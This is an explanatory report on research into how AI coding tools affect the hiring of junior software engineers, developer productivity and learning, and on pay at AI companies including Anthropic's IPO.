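Payroll counts and job adverts show which occupations are shrinking, but usually not whether the employers use AI, so some researchers have compared firms that adopted AI with firms that had not. The strongest of these studies, by Raymond and Dillon, suggests that GitHub Copilot led large firms to hire fewer junior software engineers. Other studies have found almost no effect on jobs, or faster growth at firms that adopted AI. The findings probably differ in large part because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools.

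### Why a plain comparison misleads

Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's licence records to see when each of their 5,414 firms first bought Copilot. These firms employ about 38% of US programmers, and all of them already paid GitHub for the system where they store and review code. The counts of staff, hires and departures came from Revelio Labs, which builds work histories from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn.

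By June 2025, 3,368 of the firms had bought Copilot. These firms were already larger and growing faster than the others before Copilot went on sale to businesses. In September 2022, they had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at the other firms, and their workforces had grown by 10.5% over the previous year, compared with 5.4%.

In a plain difference-in-differences comparison around ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at firms that bought the tools fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. AI therefore appears to destroy jobs by the first measure and create them by the second.

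Both results can appear even if the tool does nothing. In this invented example, each group of firms starts with 1,000 engineers and loses 200 a year, and the tool has no effect on anyone:

| | Hires in the boom year | Hires a year later | Engineers after the boom year | Engineers a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that later buy the tool | 400 | 250 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Firms that never buy it | 250 | 200 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

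Hiring falls by 150 at the buyers and by 50 at the other firms, so a researcher who compared hiring would conclude that the tool reduced hires by 100. A researcher who compared headcount would conclude that it added 50 jobs, because the buyers' staff grew by 50 while the other firms' stayed the same. Both differences would actually come from the size of the buyers' earlier boom.

### Contract reviews as an instrument

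Before developers at a large firm can use new software, legal, security and purchasing staff have to vet the supplier and agree terms, and it takes effort to bring them together. Firms that already used GitHub brought these staff together anyway for a scheduled contract review, roughly once a year, where they adjusted the number of licences they paid for. Before Copilot went on sale, the share of firms adding GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

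A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore consider Copilot with little extra effort, while a firm with a review in November had to wait or start a separate purchase. GitHub had set these dates before it released the business version of Copilot, so they should be unrelated to how fast a firm was growing. Economists call something like the review date an instrumental variable, or instrument, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing who gets a treatment. Comparing firms by review date avoids comparing eager buyers with reluctant ones.

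Review dates influenced purchases. Among firms that had not yet bought Copilot, about 4% bought it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Firms with early and late reviews had similar industries, hiring rates and proportions of junior staff. However, the firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had signed up the biggest customers early in the calendar year and subsequent reviews stayed in the same months. When Raymond and Dillon allowed hiring trends to differ by firm size and industry, their estimate for technical hiring changed by less than one percentage point.

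### From the effect of a review to the effect of adoption

A year after their review, firms were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had theirs, and their quarterly hiring of technical staff was about 7% lower. Technical staff here include software, data, security and infrastructure engineers, among others.

That 7% is an average over all the firms that had a review, including those that had already bought Copilot and those that still hadn't. If a review affects hiring only by leading some firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall must come from the 21.5% that had it only because of the review. Raymond and Dillon measure hiring in logarithms, in which the 7% fall is −0.073. Dividing by 0.215 gives the change at those firms, −0.340, so adoption cut their technical hiring to 0.71 times its former level (e^−0.340), a fall of 29%. A firm that used to hire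 55 technical workers a quarter would hire about 39.

The same calculation gives these results for the fourth quarter after a review:

| Outcome | Effect of a review | Effect of adopting Copilot | 95% range for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
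| Technical separations | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

All four ranges include zero, so the size of the effect at adopting firms is very uncertain. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is stronger. In monthly data, technical hiring was 7.6% lower a year after a review, a statistically significant result. The 10% fall for junior software engineers is also statistically significant. The 29% and 40% figures are best treated as rough estimates of an effect that probably exists.

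The results also apply only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easy. Firms that rushed to buy it in January 2023 may have been better prepared to use it or had more ambitious plans for new software, so their hiring could have changed by a different amount.

Raymond and Dillon found no statistically detectable change in departures, which suggests that firms adjusted by hiring less rather than by dismissing people. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large rise in departures at firms that adopted because of a review, but they do rule out a rise of more than about 12% at the average firm that had a review.

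Total technical headcount did not change significantly either, but a year is too short for a significant change to appear. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year, about 2% of the technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. If the slowdown continued, the gap would take about two years to become detectable.

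### Which engineers the firms stopped hiring

Raymond and Dillon's junior category covers interns, trainees and people early in their careers, but junior software engineers at these firms had started their jobs an average of 4.8 years after their bachelor's degree, compared with 8.7 years for experienced ones. Many of these juniors would count as senior in Westby and colleagues' study of job adverts, where the cutoff was four years' experience.

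To see whether Copilot mattered most in jobs with the most coding, Raymond and Dillon used LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that people started between 2018 and 2022. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimate the share of each job's work that Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and explaining code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality assurance engineers. It was lower for infrastructure (19%), cybersecurity (15%), systems (7%) and design engineers (5%).

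After a review, estimated junior hiring fell in all four of the roles with the most coding and rose in the other four. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. The difference between the two groups of junior jobs is about 16%, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger than for the 40% figure. A general hiring freeze is therefore a poor explanation, since it would also have reduced junior hiring in infrastructure and security.

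Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced the share of junior technical hires going into code-intensive jobs from 72% to 52%. Some of the people whom firms that adopted AI coding tools no longer hired as software engineers may have found other technical jobs.

Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before. However, those hired in the third and fourth quarters after a review were 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hiring fell by 13%, while the number of posts filled internally did not change significantly.

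The 1.3 years is the review's average effect across all the firms that had one. If Copilot were the only cause, the firms that adopted it because of their review would have had to hire people with more than six extra years of experience. That is hard to believe when the average for these jobs was less than nine years. Chance probably exaggerated the estimate, and around half of the records lack degree dates. Even the low end of the estimate's range implies about a year and a half more experience at those firms, so the direction of the effect may still be right.

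The results for India are even less precise. Coding assistants might make engineers in cheaper countries more attractive by helping them understand unfamiliar code, or might automate the well-defined tasks that firms often send abroad. A year after a review, technical hiring had fallen by about 6% in India and about 3% in firms' home countries, but the range for India runs from a fall of a third to a rise of a third. These data provide no evidence of a shift to India, but a substantial one would be hard to detect.

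### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Average technical hiring at these firms fell from 55.3 a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. That is also a 29% fall, which is a coincidence, because this figure includes everything that happened to the market. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of it Copilot could explain under three assumptions:

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the total fall |
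|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only the firms that adopted because of a review cut hiring | 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those firms did | 8.1 | 51% |

About half of the firms had Copilot by 2024, so even if all of them had cut hiring by 29%, the cuts would explain only about half of the slump. Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider economic conditions caused at least the other half. The obvious candidates are rising interest rates, the correction after the pandemic and the tax change for software development, but the data can't separate their effects.

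The "at least half" estimate assumes that eager early buyers cut hiring no more than firms that bought after a review, but Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that the early buyers might have cut more. The figure of 8.1 lost hires is also uncertain because the adoption estimate is uncertain. The remainder may also include some effects of AI. If managers at every firm, with or without Copilot, read in 2023 that AI would soon write most code and recruited fewer beginners as a result, the comparison between firms would miss this effect because hiring would have fallen equally in both groups.

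### Tests and weak points

The comparison removes the effect of expectations about AI only if all firms share them. Buying the tool may have persuaded managers that they would soon need fewer juniors, and Raymond and Dillon can't separate that effect from the effect of the time engineers actually saved. Their result therefore measures the effect of having Copilot, including any change in what firms expected from it.

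Contract reviews may also coincide with annual budgets, when firms often reset their hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no statistically significant effect on hiring. But the test could follow firms for only two quarters, and the real effect appeared mainly in the third and fourth. Two quarters after the false date, technical hiring was about 3% lower, compared with 5% at the same point after a real review, and neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. The test is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring was essentially unchanged after the false date.

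Accountants provide a better check because nearly all of the firms employ them, and they are also exposed to AI office tools and to cuts in white-collar hiring. A year after a review, the firms were hiring no fewer accountants than before. A general cut in office hiring therefore seems unlikely to explain the fall in technical hiring, although a cut to the software budget alone still could.

The comparison group also shrinks over time. Most firms had their first review during 2023, so a year later Raymond and Dillon could compare them only with firms whose reviews came unusually late. The smaller comparison group is one reason the estimates become less precise, and it limits the study to roughly the first year after a review.

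Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has received a Microsoft Research fellowship. It isn't obvious which result would suit Microsoft, because it might like customers to believe that Copilot saves labour, but a finding that it shuts out beginners is awkward publicity. The more practical problem is that other researchers would need GitHub's private contract records to repeat the analysis.

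The results cover only large, established companies. Total employment would fall by less if the applicants they turned away found work at smaller firms. It could fall by more if adopters took customers from rivals, which then hired fewer people.

The employment data end in June 2025, just before the business versions of leading coding agents became available. Agents could replace more of junior engineers' work than Copilot did, or begin to affect experienced engineers.

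### Firms that recruited people to introduce AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied many more firms but measured adoption less directly. They counted a US firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work, such as an engineer to connect a chatbot to its customer records. Between September 2021 and March 2025, 10,433 of 281,111 firms did so. Adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and were more often in information or professional services. The study covers all occupations, not only engineers.

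Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at the adopters, as it had since 2015. The fall in junior employment was about 7% steeper in occupations with high AI exposure.

The smooth path before 2023 makes this evidence stronger than a simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with other firms. If the adopters had been going through a boom and correction of their own, their junior employment should have risen faster than other firms' in 2021, but it didn't. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether adopters had reacted more strongly to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. They found no sign of it, but none of those changes was as large as the increases that began in 2022.

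The early start of the decline is harder to explain. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it placed its first AI advert in 2025. Junior employment started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the 10,433 firms had placed one. Some were probably using AI already. Others may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, or may have been turning away from beginners for other reasons.

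They dealt with part of this problem by lining up the firms by the date of their first AI advert. Junior employment shows no unusual trend before that date, starts to fall about two quarters after it and is 8% lower after two years. This is their best evidence that adoption itself matters, but it can't rule out that a single decision caused both changes, such as a new strategy that called for AI specialists and fewer trainees.

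Most of the fall came from hiring. After 2022, junior hiring at adopters fell by about four people a quarter relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80%, because they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 15 a quarter, so the fall was closer to 25%.

Even that figure may be too high, because Hosseini and Lichtinger compared numbers of hires rather than percentages. If every firm had cut junior hiring by a fifth, adopters would have gone from 15 hires to 12 and the others from about four to about three. AI would seem to have cost adopters roughly two extra hires, even though all firms had cut by the same percentage. The 8 and 9% falls in junior employment don't have this weakness, because they are measured relative to each firm's size.

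### Almost no effect in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found hardly any effect in Denmark, where government records show workers' earnings and hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including IT support, marketing and teaching, and linked the answers to monthly records up to December 2024. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the number of workplaces as 7,000.

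Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's release, neither the workers who used chatbots nor the workplaces that adopted them showed any change in earnings or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same result for early adopters, workplaces that had invested heavily and early-career workers. Employers did give workers new tasks, such as producing content with AI.

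Much of this is compatible with Raymond and Dillon's results. If a firm with 8,000 employees cuts its technical hiring from 55 to 39 a quarter, it makes 16 fewer hires, or 0.2% of its workforce. After a year the gap is less than 1%, which is within the range that the Danish study can't rule out. Data on the earnings and hours of people who already have jobs also provide little information about applicants who never got one.

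The findings on early-career jobs are harder to reconcile. General chatbots may affect hiring less than a tool built for programmers, especially when most of the workers studied are not programmers. The Danish study also had no equivalent of GitHub's review dates. If employers that were already growing introduced chatbots sooner, their growth could hide a small loss of junior jobs.

### Studies that find growth at adopters

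Two 2026 studies found more hiring at firms that use AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payments that 21,559 US firms made through Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, to Revelio's staff records. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

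PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee a month in their first three months, while light spenders paid $2.78. The growth is measured over two years, in data that run to February 2026.

These amounts suggest that AI spending is partly a sign of growth rather than its cause. At $33.67 per employee per month, a firm with 100 employees spends about $40,000 a year on AI. If it then hires ten people at $100,000 each, it spends another $1 million a year. AI might have made the firm productive enough to need them, but a firm that has just raised money or won a large contract would also buy more software and hire more people. In Raymond and Dillon's study, firms that later bought Copilot were growing almost twice as fast as other firms before they could buy it.

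*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) studied the same tool as Raymond and Dillon. Firms that adopted Copilot were 3 to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. Their new hires also listed about 5% more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills. These are correlations, so faster growth among adopters could again explain part of the result. In an interview with the software company Probabl, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Carpanelli said that the data so far did not support one-for-one replacement of engineers, but that almost nothing was known about the medium and long run.

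The difference between whether a firm hires and how many people it hires may also matter. A large firm that used to hire 18 engineers a month and now hires 13 still hires someone every month, so its probability of hiring does not change. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews affected how many technical workers a firm hired in a month, but not whether it hired any. Baird and colleagues' result could therefore reflect small firms that hire occasionally, while Raymond and Dillon's describes companies that recruit all the time.

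### What explains the differences

Raymond and Dillon, Hosseini and Lichtinger, and Kharazian and colleagues all used data from Revelio, so the employment records are not the main source of their disagreement. The studies differ in how they define adopters and which firms they compare adopters with. Different kinds of firm buy a coding assistant for most of a technical department, advertise for an AI specialist or pay for AI tools on a company card.

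If growing firms adopt AI sooner, a comparison that ignores this will make AI look better for employment than it is, and could make a small fall in junior hiring look like a rise. The bias runs the other way when adopters cut hiring after a boom, as Copilot's buyers did after 2022. Raymond and Dillon's method addresses both problems, so their finding deserves the most weight for junior software engineers at large firms.

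The growth could also be partly real. Small firms can often respond to cheaper software by taking on more projects, whereas a multinational may use the savings to limit hiring. Some of the beginners large companies no longer hire may be working at Ramp's heavy spenders, but this is a guess, because neither group of studies follows individuals from one employer to the next.

Researchers could use Raymond and Dillon's method to study what happens when firms buy coding agents. The method relies on the dates of scheduled contract reviews, because software companies sell most new AI products to large customers through existing contracts. Large companies could not buy the business version of Claude Code until August 2025, so if the effect again takes three or four quarters to appear, the first useful data would date from the second half of 2026.

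## Experiments on programmers' speed and learning

Experiments can measure how AI affects engineers' work because researchers decide at random who may use it, or on which tasks, so the groups with and without it differ only by chance. Comparisons between firms can show how many engineers a company hired after buying an AI tool, but not this effect. Early trials of coding assistants found large gains. A 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but the tools have improved greatly since then. Evidence from 2026 suggests that coding agents now raise output, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

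### The first trials of coding assistants

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The task suited AI unusually well, because it was self-contained and programmers have published many similar programs for a model to learn from. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a task closer to their normal work. Those with three AI features finished 21% faster than those without.

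Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, measured developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest, to help decide how widely to use it. The researchers counted pull requests, batches of code changes that an engineer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the product. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

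| Company | Developers analysed | Extra pull requests among users | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. Accenture also abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

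The 26% applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose above 40% only after two reminder emails five months later. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, developers who were offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, completed about 5% more pull requests than the others, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

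Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code they saw, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

Less experienced developers seem to have gained most, although the data on this come only from Microsoft. Pull requests rose by 40% among developers in junior grades and by 7% among those in senior grades. They rose by 39% among people who had been at the company for less than the median time, which was between two and four years, and by 13% among the rest. These gaps could be due to chance. Even if they are real, firms would not necessarily hire more novices, because AI may also take over the simple tasks that novices would have done.

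### The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial

A developer can produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by setting the tasks in advance. For METR's trial, they recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

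The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When developers were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% range of 2 to 39%. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought they had saved 20%. The forecasts of 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts were even further out. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the results work out as follows:

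| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 |
| Measured time | 71 |

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where the AI tools available then might well have saved time.

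The developers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specific to AI rather than a general trouble with judging time. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

Employers often have little except such impressions to go on. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Respondents widely reported faster work and better quality, but most of their teams had no objective measure of either. A manager who had asked METR's 16 developers whether AI saved time would have been told that it cut their working time by a fifth, when it had actually made their work take almost a fifth longer.

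### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but the returning developers' estimate differs greatly from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

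METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

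A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take ten hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 20, a saving of 44%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial measures no saving.

Agents caused other measurement problems. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some finished fewer of the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none.

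METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants told its researchers so. That is reasonable given how much the tools improved, but it relies partly on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in 2025. According to VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, technical workers told METR in another survey that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. This doesn't measure speed, since people may also use AI for work they would not otherwise have attempted.

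METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials with set tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI either always or never. The last option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder because half of them would have to give up AI entirely.

### Coding agents at whole companies

Researchers increasingly use company records, which cover many more people but lack a random control group. The largest gain comes from a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Most used Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

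Little changed when the order went out, but the company came close to its target in April 2026, after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. That estimate excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month, which is one reason it is lower than the company's overall doubling. The extra pull requests were larger than before and included a higher share of new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split the same work into more pull requests.

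The gain was about the same for junior and senior engineers, unlike in the Copilot trials. It was concentrated in code the company had started since 2022 and was barely visible in its older systems, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least on large, mature projects.

Each reviewer had to review about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more of the code than human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but a flat rate still means twice as many reversals if the number of changes doubles. Output was also highest in the final months of the study, which left too little time for slow-developing faults to show up.

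He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, because the first to adopt AI had already been much more productive than their colleagues. But developers may still have used AI more in months when they had more to build. The same problem affects a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. The software company He and colleagues studied was also unusually well suited to AI, so they treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

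A better model does not necessarily lead to more finished work. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off all customers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Its users had to switch to weaker models, the best of which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this interruption to compare how often Fable 5 users and developers who had never used it got their pull requests merged, and finds no gain from the higher-scoring models. He et al. also found no clear jump in output after any of three major model releases, although their data don't show which model each developer used.

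These results compare one strong model with another, so they don't measure the value of having an agent. The share of pull requests that a team merges is also a narrow measure, because developers may give a better model harder tasks. Still, the evidence is a reason to doubt managers who conclude from rising test scores that they will soon need fewer engineers.

Other studies estimate how long the finished work would have taken a person without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate this for every change merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They estimated that on a small but growing share of working days, individual contributors produced more than an experienced engineer could have done in 24 hours without AI. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its own technical staff saved. Neither study has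 a comparison group, and the people studied are not typical programmers, since they work at an AI company or evaluate AI for a living.

Studies of programmers' productivity are hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures across the research, and a typical study used five of them. They conclude that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds everywhere.

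### Learning a new library with and without AI

Measures of output also don't show whether engineers learn while they work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

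The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to do it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

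Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
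| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The people who asked questions to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, and the ones who wrote their own code were also among the fastest. But the groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach. More curious or more able people may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

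Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment is therefore better evidence about engineers learning an unfamiliar tool than about beginners learning to program. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it doesn't measure what they would remember months later. In early pilots, 25 to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

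The assistant in that trial only answered in a chat window. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits the code directly. It asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, using either the agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, because they started with a better program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending the game.

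A company that counts pull requests would see the students' faster start but not their weaker understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this a gap in measurement. Usage data cover huge numbers of people but record only how they use their existing skills. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

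### From faster tasks to fewer jobs

None of these trials measured how many engineers a firm wants to employ. That depends largely on how much more software its customers would buy, but also on the work engineers do besides coding. At the company that He and colleagues studied, faster coding created more code to review. A firm in that position might need more people who can judge code, or it might trust automated reviewers to do it.

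The trials measured output gains among people the companies had already hired, so these gains are compatible with the fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon found after large firms bought Copilot.

The student experiment suggests one way AI could directly affect hiring. Background knowledge predicted how well students did with the chatbot, but with the agent, novices' programs met about as many requirements as those of more skilled students. Employers may therefore learn little about who understands the code from a coding test that allows agents. They might ask applicants to explain their work, or they might rely more on years of experience, and relying on experience would make it harder for beginners to get hired.

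Employers could have had a reason to cut hiring in 2025 despite the slowdown in METR's first trial. The experts in that trial expected AI to save almost 40% of developers' time, and a manager who shared that belief could have decided to recruit fewer engineers while the tools were making the existing ones slower.

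## Pay of AI researchers, machine learning engineers and product engineers

A few AI companies reportedly offered $100 million or more each to a very small number of researchers, in the same years that large firms hired fewer junior engineers. Machine learning engineers typically earn 5 to 30% more than product engineers at the same level. Product engineers' pay has roughly kept up with prices since 2022, or risen slightly faster.

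### Salary, bonus and shares

Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares. Salaries and bonuses are easy to compare, and so are shares in publicly traded companies, which have a market price every trading day. Shares in private companies are harder to compare because their stated value usually comes from the last time investors bought some, and employees can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale.

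Companies give shares to employees in two main forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, so the gain is whatever the share is worth above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share once the employee has worked for an agreed time. Both usually vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments, commonly over four years, and lose any unvested portion if they leave early.

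Anthropic's value rose so fast before it went public in November 2026 that two people in the same job could have very different pay. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, according to the investor-research company Sacra. It went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026).

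Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in March 2025 on a salary of $300,000, with $1 million of shares vesting over four years. At the share price that day, total pay was $550,000 a year. The company's value had risen 24-fold by the listing, but the share price rose less because Anthropic had issued new shares. If the share price rose fifteenfold, one year's shares became worth $3.75 million and that year's pay about $4 million. A colleague who joined in February 2026 with the same salary and the same dollar value of shares received roughly a fifth as many shares and gained much less. A pay survey could record any of these amounts for the same job.

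Employees also can't always turn these gains into cash. Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, at a slightly lower valuation than new investors had just paid. After the listing, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings.

News reports of Anthropic's listing valued the average employee's equity at about $44 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains the calculation. Anthropic had 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, together worth $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83. Dividing by about 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million each. This figure is before tax, includes restricted stock units that had not yet vested, and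 does not subtract the average of $2.91 a share that employees had to pay to exercise their options.

Holdings were also very unevenly distributed. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If all of these people still worked there, the median holding would be about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which added about $7.5 million to the average holding.

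Anthropic's accounts provide a steadier measure. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reading of the same filing, puts share awards at $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion total. That works out at about $830,000 a year per person in shares and $450,000 in salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes.

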